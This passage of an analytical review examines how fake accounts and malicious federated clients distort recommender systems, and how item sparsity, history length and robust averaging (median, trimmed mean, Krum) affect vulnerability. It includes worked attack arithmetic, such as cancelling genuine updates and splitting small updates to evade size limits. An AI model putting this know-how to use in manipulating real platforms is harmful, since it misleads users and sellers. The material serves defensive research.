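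The divergence is hard to interpret, so Yan and Van Roy convert it into prediction accuracy. Put ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality, a result from information theory, implies that the typical (root-mean-square) change in the predicted rating is at most the square root of half the distortion. If users simply like or dislike products, the share of correct predictions cannot fall by more than this amount either:

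$$\text{loss of accuracy}\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

The table shows the largest loss that this formula allows, in percentage points.

| Share of fake accounts | After 1 rating | After 5 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 23.0 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 5.9 |

In Yan and Van Roy's example, a system predicts 80% of ratings correctly without fake accounts. If 10% of accounts are fake, it can keep this figure at about 75% by asking new users to rate 21 products before they receive recommendations. If half are fake, the same guarantee takes 139 ratings. The permitted loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes four times as many.

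Many real users never reach 21 ratings. The average user in the Amazon Instant Video data has about ten. At that number, the upper bound on the loss is 7.3 points with 10% fake accounts and 2.2 points with 1%, though a particular attack may do much less damage.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound limits average distortion, so it offers little protection against an attack on one product. Suppose every honest customer dislikes a certain product. Fake accounts make up 10% of the total, and they rate this product as liked but copy honest customers' ratings of everything else. The copied ratings fit the user as well as the honest ones do, so the user's history never reduces the weight the recommender gives the fake accounts. The predicted chance that the user will like the product rises from 0 to 10% and stays there even after the user has rated 1,000 other products. This single prediction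 uses the attacker's whole budget of 0.105.

Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they give no guarantee for individual products. They chose the average because an operator does not know how many manipulators there are or what they want. The average is better suited to attacks meant to make recommendations worse overall than to a seller promoting one product. Protecting a single product takes other measures, such as limiting how much raters without a track record can change its score.

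A real customer whose tastes differ from those of earlier honest customers may happen to agree with the fake accounts, and each agreement gives those accounts more weight. The proof does not rule this out for an individual, because its imaginary user represents customers only on average, as the honest data describe them.

### Why nearest neighbours can stay misled

Nearest-neighbour methods have no comparable guarantee. Yan and Van Roy constructed an example in which more ratings never help. All honest users like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones, but each has left some pairs of products (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) unrated. Each honest account has a matching fake one that copies its ratings and rates the missing pairs the opposite way.

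A new honest user then rates the products in order. The system predicts each rating from the accounts that have rated the product and agree best with the user so far. For each odd-numbered product, a third of these accounts are honest, a third are fake with a correct copied rating, and a third are fake with an invented, wrong rating. The system therefore predicts 2/3 instead of 1. It predicts the even-numbered products correctly, so the root-mean-square error is $1/(3\sqrt2)$, or about 0.24, however many products the user has rated. With the same share of fake accounts, the error bound for a linear recommender is below this from the seventh rating onwards and falls to 0.02 by the thousandth.

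Once the user has rated the product, fake accounts with the wrong rating become less similar to the user. But honest accounts that left the product blank also fall behind in similarity, because they gain no new agreement with the user. The honest and fake groups shrink at the same rate, and half of the remaining fake accounts are wrong about the next odd-numbered product. A linear recommender avoids this because it compares how well the honest and fake data as a whole predict the user's ratings.

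This is an extreme case, with one fake account for every honest one and honest users who all share the same tastes. Yan and Van Roy accept that a different nearest-neighbour design might withstand this attack, but argue that it is hard to know whether any given design would withstand every attack.

### A test on Netflix ratings

To test these methods on real data, Yan and Van Roy sampled 5,000 Netflix users who had given 200,000 ratings to 500 films. They used 4,000 as honest training data and the other 1,000 as test users. They then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake accounts, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data. The fake accounts gave the top rating to 250 randomly chosen films and typical ratings to the others, and they left the same share of films unrated as honest users did.

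The researchers compared kernel density estimation, a nearest-neighbour method with ten neighbours, and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes sorts customers into types and learns the ratings each type tends to give. It behaves like a linear recommender when the training data are large enough, under certain assumptions about which ratings are missing. For each test user, they predicted between 1 and 40 ratings in sequence, with and without the fake accounts, and measured how much the predictions changed.

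With all three methods, the fake accounts changed predictions less as users gave more ratings. For users with long histories, naive Bayes and kernel density estimation were much more stable than nearest neighbours. Their distortion always stayed below the theoretical limit, while that of nearest neighbours went far above it. On a five-star scale, the limit for 40 ratings is 0.15 stars with 10% fake accounts, 0.27 with 30% and 0.37 with 50%.

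The ranking was different for short histories, with naive Bayes and nearest neighbours both more distorted than kernel density estimation. Yan and Van Roy attribute this to how the methods treat missing ratings. Suppose half of the honest accounts like every product and the other half have rated nothing. An equal number of fake accounts is then added, half of which dislike every product and half of which have rated nothing. For a new user's first product, a nearest-neighbour method ignores the missing ratings, so the fake accounts cut its prediction from 1 to 1/2. Kernel density estimation treats a missing rating as equally likely to be a like or a dislike, so its prediction starts near 3/4 and also falls to 1/2. Its drop is half as large only because its initial prediction was less confident.

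The stability did not come from ignoring the data, since naive Bayes had the lowest prediction error of the three methods for users with long histories, and nearest neighbours had the highest. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system at the time, and Yan and Van Roy offer them as starting points for better designs.

### Less active users are not always more exposed

The bound and the Netflix test both suggest that a longer history makes a user safer. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, found that this depends on the dataset. They compared MovieLens-1M (6,040 users, with an average of 166 ratings each) with a sample of Yelp business ratings (5,135 users, with an average of 4.8 each). They split the users in each dataset at the median number of ratings.

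Their attacks aimed to get one low-ranked item into one particular user's top ten. In the first type of attack, the attacker knew some of that user's preferences, and in the second, the attacker knew of similar users. They tested both types against four recommenders: nearest neighbours based on similar users, nearest neighbours based on similar items, a regression model that also relates items to one another, and matrix factorisation. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four recommenders and over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake profiles.

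| Dataset | Attacker's knowledge | Less active users | More active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Some of the victim's preferences | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| MovieLens-1M | Users similar to the victim | 42.0% | 25.6% |
| Yelp | Some of the victim's preferences | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Yelp | Users similar to the victim | 66.7% | 72.5% |

Less active users were easier to mislead on MovieLens, while more active users were easier to mislead on Yelp. The gap on Yelp was small when the attacker knew similar users, and the paper gives no margins of error. With 200 or 500 fake profiles, the average differences were in the same directions, but the second type of attack on Yelp succeeded about 96% of the time for both groups.

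Deldjoo and colleagues suspect that the difference in sparsity explains the reversal. A less active Yelp user may have too few ratings for an attacker to imitate. A more active MovieLens user has neighbours with many ratings, so an attacker needs many fake profiles to outweigh those neighbours. Comparing the two datasets cannot confirm this conjecture, because they differ in many other ways.

The split between less and more active users also means different things in different datasets. MovieLens-1M includes only people with at least 20 ratings, so its less active users probably have longer histories than most of Yelp's more active users. Exposure might therefore rise over a user's first few ratings, as fake accounts gain ratings to match, and fall later as evidence from honest ratings builds up. This would fit both sets of results and the point about accidental overlap, but testing it would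 require following users of one service from their first rating to their hundredth.

The type of recommender also mattered. When the attacker knew some of the victim's preferences, small attacks on the Yelp system based on similar items succeeded for 6.7% of less active users and 35.0% of more active ones. On MovieLens, the same attack on the system based on similar users succeeded more often for less active users, at 30.2% compared with 9.2% for more active ones. With matrix factorisation, small attacks succeeded slightly more often for more active users in all four comparisons, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points.

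In matrix factorisation, one reason a longer history can increase exposure is that the user's vector can grow with more ratings. Fake ratings shift an item's vector, which changes a user's predicted rating by the inner product of that shift and the user's vector. In the earlier example with one number per vector, the penalty kept the user's number at 1 after one rating and let it grow to about 1.9 after twenty. The same shift in the item would therefore move the prediction almost twice as far after twenty ratings as after one. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) reports that attacks more often affected users whose data the model fitted closely, although a close fit is not the same as a long history.

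### Recent evidence on short histories

Many recent experiments on fake profiles provide little evidence about cold-start users. The popularity comparisons in *IndirectAD* and by Xie and colleagues do not separate users with short histories from the rest. Xie and colleagues grouped users by gender instead. They also removed users with fewer than 15 interactions from Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, and users with fewer than 10 from their Amazon book data. *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) examined systems that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. Fake users substantially changed real users' recommendation lists, but the standard measures of quality barely changed. The paper leaves datasets with shorter histories, such as those from Amazon, to future work.

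*Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (2026) gives a closer breakdown by history length, but for noisy data rather than attacks. It presents a method for reducing the effect of misleading interactions and divides MovieLens-1M users into five equal groups by activity. Compared with an alternative method, it improved a measure of how many relevant films appear in the top five by 15.9% for the least active group and 7.6% for the most active. The paper attributes this to one misleading interaction having more influence when a user has few others. That explanation fits an accidental click in the user's own history, but a fake profile leaves that history untouched and acts through the items and the other users, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks.

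On MovieLens-1M, comparisons between users with short and long histories also mix up activity with film popularity. In *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026), the films held back for testing had an average of 933 interactions for the least active fifth of users and 545 for the most active fifth. A method that works especially well on popular films could therefore appear to help less active users more. In the Amazon data on sports products, the averages stayed between about 36 and 39 across all five groups, so that dataset is better for this comparison.

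## Are sparser datasets more vulnerable? What the comparisons show

Few experiments follow the same users as their histories grow, but many run one attack on several datasets. Some researchers conclude from such comparisons that sparser datasets are easier to attack. Fang and colleagues suggested this after testing an attack on MovieLens-100K and the sparser Amazon Instant Video dataset.

Their main experiments used a graph-based recommender, which treats users and items as points in a network and each rating as a link between a user and an item. Higher ratings make stronger links. To make recommendations, the system simulates a random walk that starts from the user and chooses each link with a probability proportional to its strength. In these tests, the walk had a 30% chance of jumping back to the start at each step. The system recommends the items the walk visits most often, excluding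 those the user has already rated.

The attacker in these experiments knew the algorithm and every rating in the dataset. The table below gives the average top-ten hit ratio for ten target items with at most five genuine ratings each.

| Attack size | MovieLens-100K: fake accounts | MovieLens-100K: hit ratio | Amazon: fake accounts | Amazon: hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.00% | 0 | 0.01% |
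| 0.5% | 5 | 0.05% | 25 | 2.85% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.42% | 51 | 5.76% |
| 3% | 28 | 1.04% | 152 | 17.27% |
| 5% | 47 | 1.31% | 254 | 28.45% |

The same kind of fake profiles produced an even wider gap between the datasets when used against matrix factorisation, this time with randomly chosen targets. With 1% fake users, the hit ratio rose from 1.04% to 1.24% on MovieLens and from 0.01% to 41.58% on Amazon.

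Fang and colleagues only speculate that sparsity is the reason, suggesting that sparse data make it easier to create accounts resembling many genuine users. The random walk suggests a simpler explanation. If four genuine users and one fake account have given an item the same score, a fifth of the steps leaving that item lead to the fake account. If the fake account's eleven ratings are also equal, one in eleven of the steps from there leads to the target. Ignoring jumps back to the start, about one in 55 walks that reach the item will continue to the target. With 59 genuine raters, the average per item on MovieLens-100K, it would be one in 660. This effect depends on the number of ratings per item rather than on the percentage of empty cells.

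### What a percentage of users hides

In each row of the table, the Amazon attacker has more than five times as many accounts as the MovieLens attacker. The gap in hit ratio is smaller when the numbers of accounts are similar. At an attack size of 1%, the Amazon hit ratio is 14 times the MovieLens one. It is only about four times as high when 51 accounts on Amazon are compared with 47 on MovieLens, and less than three times as high when 25 on Amazon are compared with 28 on MovieLens.

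The length of the fake profiles also favours the Amazon attacker. With eleven ratings per profile, an attack size of 1% adds about 0.1% to the number of ratings on MovieLens and 1.1% on Amazon.

Setting the attack size as a percentage also creates a direct link between sparsity and dilution. Let $U$, $I$ and $R$ be the numbers of genuine users, items and ratings, and let the attacker add $aU$ accounts that all rate the target. The average item has $R/I$ genuine ratings, so if the target is an average item, the number of genuine ratings for each fake one is

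$$\frac{R/I}{aU}=\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{R}{U\,I}=\frac{\text{density}}{a}$$

where density is the share of cells that contain a rating, or 1 minus sparsity. In experiments with a fixed percentage of fake users, sparser datasets therefore always have fewer genuine ratings per fake one. With a fixed number of accounts, this is no longer true.

| Dataset | Empty | Genuine ratings per item | Genuine per fake rating, 1% fake users | Genuine per fake rating, 50 fake users |
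|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 93.7% | 59 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Amazon Instant Video | 99.9% | 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MovieLens 32M | about 99.8% | about 400 | about 0.2 | about 8 |

On these figures, MovieLens 32M looks much more exposed than MovieLens-100K to an attack by 1% of users, though on the larger dataset that would take more than 2,000 accounts. Against 50 accounts, the average film in MovieLens 32M is better protected, even though a larger share of the dataset's cells is empty. If fake accounts take money or effort to create, comparing the datasets at a fixed number of accounts is usually closer to the attacker's real choice. Having few ratings per item is a weakness in both comparisons. It also matters in federated systems, where *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) finds that most long-tail items have a lower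 breakdown point, meaning that a smaller share of false updates can defeat a robust average.

The choice of target items made little difference to the comparison, though it could also have distorted it, since five ratings are typical for an item on Amazon but few for one on MovieLens. When Fang and colleagues picked the targets at random, adding 1% fake users raised the hit ratio from 0.22% to 0.69% on MovieLens and from 0.19% to 6.25% on Amazon, which is close to the pattern for rarely rated items.

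### Regressions on thousands of simulated attacks

Comparing two datasets can't show which difference between them matters, because they differ in too many ways. *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) instead uses many small samples from three large datasets: MovieLens-20M, Yelp's business ratings, and listening records from the music service Last.fm, converted to a five-point scale. Merra, one of the researchers, later described the work in detail in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021).

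For each sample, they randomly chose 100 to 2,500 users and 100 to 2,500 items, and kept the resulting table if its density fell within a set range. They collected 600 samples from each dataset. They then ran six types of attack on three recommenders, with fake users equal to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the genuine ones, making 97,200 simulated attacks in total. They drew the target items equally from all four quarters of the popularity ranking, so the results apply to items in general, not only to rarely rated ones.

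The outcome $y$ was the increase in the target items' top-ten hit ratio. The researchers fitted it with a linear regression on six properties of the sample:

$$y=\theta_0+\theta_1\log_{10}(\text{density})+\theta_2\log_{10}(\text{size})+\theta_3\log_{10}(\text{shape})+\dots+\varepsilon$$

Size is the number of users times the number of items, and shape is the number of users divided by the number of items. The remaining three properties measure how unevenly ratings are spread across items, how unevenly they are spread across users, and how much scores vary. The thesis gives the coefficients for attacks with 1% fake users.

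Together, the six properties explained between 66% and 91% of the variation in attack success, depending on the dataset, attack and recommender. These figures do not isolate density's share, but its coefficient was negative in 49 of the 54 combinations, meaning that attacks did worse on denser samples. When the researchers combined the three datasets in one regression, it was negative for all 18 pairs of attack and recommender. Because the regression uses base-10 logarithms, doubling the density changes the predicted outcome by about 0.3 times the coefficient.

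| Recommender | Density coefficient across six attacks | Predicted effect of doubling density on the hit-ratio gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, similar users | −0.45 to −0.73 | 13 to 22 points lower |
| Nearest neighbours, similar items | −0.25 to −0.59 | 8 to 18 points lower |
| Matrix factorisation | −0.14 to −0.33 | 4 to 10 points lower |

The five exceptions all involved matrix factorisation on Yelp. There, denser samples were easier to attack with every method except the one that used popular items as fillers. The coefficients were about +0.4, so doubling the density would raise the attacker's gain by about 12 points.

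The combined regression gives each dataset its own baseline, so the density coefficient comes only from comparing samples of the same dataset. It does not test whether Yelp is easier to attack than MovieLens because Yelp is sparser. The average increases in hit ratio for the three datasets do not follow the order of their densities. When the attack used random fillers and the recommender predicted from similar users, the hit ratio rose by 18 points on the average MovieLens sample (average density 1.9%), 61 on Yelp (0.7%) and 72 on Last.fm (1.6%).

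The size of the catalogue may explain part of this. The Last.fm samples had about 98,000 cells on average, compared with about 600,000 for the other two. In a catalogue of 100 items, the smallest the sampling allowed, a top-ten list holds a tenth of the items, so a small rise in predicted rating can be enough to put an item on it. Merra argues similarly that attacks did better in samples with more users per item because the target had fewer rivals. But more users also meant more fake accounts, because the attack size was a percentage of users.

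Fixing fake users at 1% also makes the density result hard to interpret. Doubling the density then doubles the number of genuine ratings per fake one, so dilution alone would produce a negative coefficient. Merra suggests another reason, that more genuine ratings improve the similarity scores that nearest-neighbour methods depend on, but the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

The samples also don't cover the very low densities of the full datasets. The sparsest MovieLens sample had ratings in 1% of its cells, compared with 0.54% for all of MovieLens-20M. The sparsest Last.fm sample had a density of 0.4%, about ten times that of the full dataset. The thesis gives the permitted range as 0.05% to 1%, but its table of sample statistics lists densities from 0.2% to 8.5%. Applying the coefficients to a full catalogue would mean extrapolating to much emptier tables with many more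 items.

Research on recommendation accuracy suggests using more direct measures than density. In *Explaining the Performance of Collaborative Filtering Methods with Optimal Data Characteristics*, Poudel and Bikdash (2023) took about 3,000 samples from each of three datasets and tested seven recommenders on them without an attack. A regression that used only ratings per user and ratings per item explained at least 70% of the variation in accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and recommender. A similar regression for attacks would also need to include the number of fake accounts.

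### Noise in the embeddings

Denser data also reduced the damage in an experiment without fake profiles. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) trained a matrix factorisation model and then made small changes to its user and item vectors, chosen to harm the recommendations most. They wanted to find out whether small changes to the trained vectors, such as those that might occur when the system adds new users or products, could disrupt the recommendations. They point out that the experiment does not represent an intruder editing the model.

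To vary the density, they made ten versions of MovieLens-1M by removing users and items with fewer than $k$ interactions, raising $k$ from 10 to 100. They measured the damage with nDCG, a score that rises when the films a user chose appear nearer the top of the list. The changes reduced this score by 43.8% in a version with 5.1% of its cells filled, and by 28.9% in one with 13.9% filled.

Removing inactive users and rarely watched films made the dataset denser, but it also made the table smaller and changed the ratio of users to items. Anelli and colleagues found that the damage increased with the size of the table and with the number of users per item, so these changes may account for some of the apparent benefit of density. The remaining users and items also had longer histories. The experiment shows that a model trained on the active core of MovieLens is more stable, but it doesn't show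 that filling more cells would have made the original model equally stable.

The relationship between density and damage almost disappeared with adversarial training, which adds harmful changes to the vectors during training so the model learns to withstand them. Without it, the line relating damage to density was about 26 times as steep. Sparsity may therefore matter much less for some training methods than for others.

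Standard test datasets often leave out users or items with little data. *IndirectAD* excluded users and items with fewer than five interactions from its Amazon and Steam data, and MovieLens-1M only includes users with at least 20 ratings. This filtering usually increases density, so comparisons of filtered datasets can miss the cases in which sparsity should matter most. The filtering rules may also differ between datasets, which may explain some of the measured difference in vulnerability.

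### How sparse data can hinder an attacker

An attacker needs information about real customers to make fake accounts resemble them, and a sparse table contains less of it. The attacker may not have the whole table either. *Spattack* (2025) argues that attacks designed with all or most of the interaction data are often unrealistic because the data are typically sparse, distributed or protected for privacy.

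In Fang and colleagues' experiments, however, lack of information was a smaller handicap on the sparser dataset. One of the simpler comparison attacks chose its filler items at random and needed only the overall mean and spread of the ratings. With 5% fake users, it put rarely rated Amazon titles into the top ten of 25.0% of users, close to the 28.5% for the attack that used the whole ratings table. With 1%, the figures were 3.2% and 5.8%. On MovieLens-100K, the simple attack did not get rarely rated targets into any user's top ten at any attack size, while the informed attack did so for up to 1.3% of users.

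In a sparse dataset, a fake account is also less likely to share a rated title with a genuine user. The chance that an account with ten random filler titles shares at least one with the average user is 48% on MovieLens-100K but less than 1% on Amazon Instant Video. An attacker can make up for this with more accounts. With the 254 accounts in the 5% attack on Amazon, the chance that at least one shares a filler title with the user is about 89%. Genuine users on Amazon also have few titles in common, so few of them may match the user better than a fake account that shares a single title.

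The balance could be different for other models. The Yelp results for matrix factorisation may have arisen because the sparsest samples had too few ratings for the model to learn which users are alike. A fake profile's filler ratings would then do little to connect the target item with genuine users' tastes, and more ratings in the sample could help the attacker. The regression does not show whether this is the reason. Sparse data can also protect a single item within a dataset. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of promoting unpopular items to the small number of interactions linking them to users.

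### Results for newer recommenders

Qiao and colleagues also attacked five more recent recommenders that learn from clicks or similar signals, using two MovieLens datasets and one from Douban, a Chinese review site. There was one fake user for every 100 genuine users, and the attacker could see a quarter of the data. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the top-50 hit ratio for unpopular targets under the strongest attack they tested. The percentages of empty cells are calculated from the paper's counts of users, items and interactions.

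| Recommender | MovieLens-100K (95.9% empty) | MovieLens-1M (97.3% empty) | Douban (99.2% empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGCF | 1.49 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| LightGCN | 1.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SimGCL | 0.99 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| EGCF | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.82 |
| LightCCF | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The attack gained most on the sparsest dataset for three of the five models and on the densest for the other two. The relative increases were smallest on MovieLens-100K for all five, because its targets already reached 0.6% to 3.4% of users without an attack, compared with at most 0.05% on the other datasets.

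Douban is the sparsest of the three datasets because its catalogue contains almost 40,000 items, but its average user has about 314 interactions, compared with 59 on MovieLens-100K. Qiao and colleagues limited each fake profile to the average genuine user's activity, so a fake account on Douban could have over five times as many interactions as one on MovieLens-100K. Douban also had about 28 fake accounts, compared with nine on MovieLens-100K. The higher limit and the greater number of fake accounts could each have contributed to the larger gains on Douban.

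*IndirectAD* tested much smaller attacks, adding only one fake user for every 1,000 users in the half of the data that the attacker could use. The next table gives the gains in the top-20 hit ratio, again in percentage points, for a matrix factorisation model and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE.

| Dataset | Empty | Interactions per item | Fake accounts | Matrix factorisation | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
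|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon arts and crafts | 99.97% | 5.0 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Amazon books | 99.96% | 8.3 | 10 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Steam video games | 99.89% | 34 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MovieLens-1M | 96.1% | 233 | 3 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The gains do not increase with sparsity. Arts and crafts is the sparsest dataset and has the fewest interactions per item, but it had the smallest gain for two of the three models. MovieLens-1M is by far the densest and had the largest gain for matrix factorisation, though with only three fake accounts.

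Differences this small may be partly chance. The paper reports two sets of results for MovieLens-1M without an attack, and their hit ratios differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is about the size of the 0.42 and 0.32 gains on that dataset. On the book data, the hit ratios are multiples of about 0.095 points, which would fit a test group of roughly 1,050 people. If the group was that size, the largest gain there means 12 more people saw the target item.

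A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to delete genuine ratings at random from a single dataset while keeping the users, catalogue, targets and fake accounts the same. Separately varying the number of users, with the number of fake accounts fixed, would then show whether density has any effect beyond the number of genuine ratings per item and per user.

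## Why robust averaging fails for rarely rated items

Fake ratings affect an item through some kind of average over the people who rated it, however sparse the dataset is as a whole. Robust averages are ones that a few extreme values cannot move far. The median takes the middle value. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, a rule from machine learning, keeps only the contribution most similar to the others. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) names all three as replacements for plain averaging when many participants, some possibly hostile, train one model together.

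Suppose 50 people give a film 3 stars and ten fake accounts give it 5. The plain average is 3.33 and the median is 3. The median's breakdown point is one half, so it resists fake ratings only while genuine ones outnumber them. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings has a breakdown point of one tenth. Here it removes six of the ten fives and gives 3.17.

Below the breakdown point, an attacker can still move the median within the range of the genuine ratings, but not outside it. If five people give a film 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars, the median is 3. Two fake five-star ratings raise it to 4, although they make up only 29% of the ratings.

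### A separate condition for every item

On a site with 10,000 genuine users and 100 fake accounts, about 1% of accounts are fake, far below the breakdown points above. But if all 100 rate a film that has 40 genuine ratings, 71% of that film's ratings are false. Robust averaging therefore works only if genuine ratings outnumber false ones for each item, not just across the site.

If an item has $d$ genuine raters and $\tilde n$ fake ones, the false share is $\tilde n/(d+\tilde n)$. A robust average with breakdown point $\alpha$ loses its guarantee when this share reaches $\alpha$, which happens when

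$$d\le\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n$$

The right-hand side is $\tilde n$ for the median and $9\tilde n$ for the trimmed mean above. One hundred fake accounts can therefore defeat the median for any film with up to 100 genuine ratings, and the trimmed mean for any film with up to 900.

### Recommenders that train on users' devices

The problem is especially serious in federated recommenders, because what a fake participant sends isn't limited to a five-star scale. Usually, each user's history and vector stay on their device. A central server sends the item vectors to the devices, which send back changes called updates or gradients. The server combines these and starts another round.

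*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* examines what malicious devices can do to this process. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything.) With plain averaging, a single malicious device can stop the training. It adds up the genuine updates for each item and sends the negative of the total, so the server's average is zero and the item vector never changes.

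Most users have no history with any given item, so their updates for it are empty or zero. A median over all clients would therefore be zero, and the model would learn nothing about the item even without an attack. To avoid this, the server has to combine the updates for each item separately, using only the clients with nonzero updates for it. This leaves a rarely chosen item with few genuine updates.

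The paper estimates how many items are exposed by assuming that popularity follows a power law, in which the share of items with $x$ interactions is $Cx^{-\beta}$. At least the following share of items can then break down:

$$1-\frac{C}{\beta-1}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n\right)^{1-\beta}$$

The subtracted term is the share of items with more than $\tilde n(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ interactions, which are the only ones that keep their guarantee.

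The paper applies this to a dataset from the video game shop Steam, with 3,753 users, 5,134 games and 114,713 interactions. If 5% of clients are malicious, those 197 clients can send up to 197 false updates for each game. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, so false updates can equal or outnumber genuine ones for nearly every game.

A smaller attack would reach almost as many games. A power law that starts at one interaction fits the 97% figure if $\beta$ is about 1.66. On that curve, 37 malicious clients, or 1%, could defeat the median for about 91% of the games. This is a rough estimate based on one point of the distribution, but it shows how a small percentage of malicious clients can defeat the median for most items when those items have only a few raters.

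### Results with 3% malicious clients

In these experiments, the hit ratio measures recommendation quality. The researchers mixed each user's held-back choice with 100 random items the user had not chosen and checked whether the system ranked that choice in the top ten. A random ordering would put it there about 10% of the time.

The paper calls its attacks Spattack. A different paper, also titled *Spattack*, is about promoting items to a chosen group of users. None of the results below come from it.

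With plain averaging and 3% malicious clients, the hit ratio on Steam fell from 0.693 to 0.032, well below what a random ordering would achieve. The attackers did not need to know the genuine updates. Each of their 116 clients sent the same random numbers for every item.

The next table shows the top-ten hit ratio under a better-informed attacker, who knows all the genuine updates and reverses them. Again, 3% of clients are malicious and send updates for every item. The "size limit" column is for a rule that shrinks any update above a set size.

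| Dataset | No attack, plain average | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.405 | 0.094 | 0.273 | 0.120 | 0.046 | 0.215 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.463 | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.078 | 0.431 |
| Steam | 0.693 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

On Steam and MovieLens-1M, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all did worse than the plain average. The plain average of genuine updates and their reversals is close to zero, so the model merely fails to learn. But when most updates are false, the median is one of them and moves the item in the wrong direction.

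The size limit worked well on MovieLens-1M but did nothing on Steam, partly because the attacker splits the work among many clients. The attacker's 116 clients can cancel the genuine updates for a game with ten raters by each sending an update about a twelfth as large as the average genuine one. No reasonable limit would shrink updates that small, and they make up 116 of the 126 updates that go into the median. For a game with 1,000 raters, each false update would have to be more than eight times as large as the average genuine one, so a limit would shrink it.

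Robust averaging does help when there are few malicious clients. On MovieLens-100K, one malicious client cut the hit ratio from 0.405 to 0.100 under plain averaging, but only from 0.385 to 0.382 under the median. With nine malicious clients, or 1%, the hit ratio under the median was still 0.351.

This protection can make recommendations worse even when there is no attack. The reported percentage losses imply that, on Steam, the median reduces the hit ratio from 0.69 to about 0.50, and Krum reduces it to about 0.47.

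### How many items each client may touch

There would be 197 false updates per game only if every malicious client sent an update for every game. The average Steam user has 31 interactions. If the 116 clients in the 3% attack each sent updates for only 31 games, they could send about 3,600 in total, an average of less than one per game. If they concentrated those updates on games with five genuine raters each, they could outnumber the genuine raters on about 600 games, or 12% of the catalogue.

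*FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) limits how many items an attacker can change in a single upload and how large each change can be. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness* follows the same general set-up and also tests a version of its attack with a limit on the number of items. That limit is the length of the longest genuine user history, so it is looser than one based on a typical user. The malicious clients also chose popular items more often, which used up updates on items that are harder to attack successfully.

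With this limit on the number of items and 3% malicious clients, the informed attack left the median's hit ratio at 0.308 on MovieLens-100K and 0.364 on MovieLens-1M. Without the limit, the hit ratios were 0.273 and 0.084, so the limit made a large difference on MovieLens-1M. On Steam, the hit ratio was only 0.060 even with the limit.

The researchers did not test the trimmed mean or Krum against the limited attacks. Both rules assume a fixed number of malicious updates for each item, but here the number varied from item to item.

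A limit of this kind protects the system against someone who wants to ruin all its recommendations. It gives much less protection against a seller who wants to promote one product, because every fake client can stay within the limit and still send an update for that product.

### Counting users who have not rated the item

The count of genuine updates also depends on how the model learns from clicks. Devices usually need examples of items their users do not want, so they draw some unchosen items at random, treat them as dislikes and send updates for them as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, include these in their formula. If $\tilde p$ is the malicious share of clients and $p_j$ is the chance that a genuine client's training data contain item $j$, the expected false share of the item's updates is

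$$\frac{\tilde p}{(1-\tilde p)\,p_j+\tilde p}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each device randomly samples as many items its user has not chosen as items the user has chosen. On MovieLens-100K, a device with the average history of 106 films samples another 106 from the remaining 1,576, so even a film that nobody has chosen has about a 6.7% chance of being included. If the server selects 1,000 clients and 50 are malicious, it will receive about 64 genuine updates for that film on average, and 44% of all updates for it will be false. Zhang and colleagues did not test Amazon Instant Video, but by the same calculation, its shorter histories and larger catalogue would leave less than one genuine update on average, and 98% of the updates would be false.

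Zhang and colleagues conclude that the median cannot protect rarely chosen items, but they assume that half of all clients are malicious. If 5% are malicious, $p_j$ only has to exceed 5.3% for the median to work, and unchosen films on MovieLens-100K would meet that condition on average.

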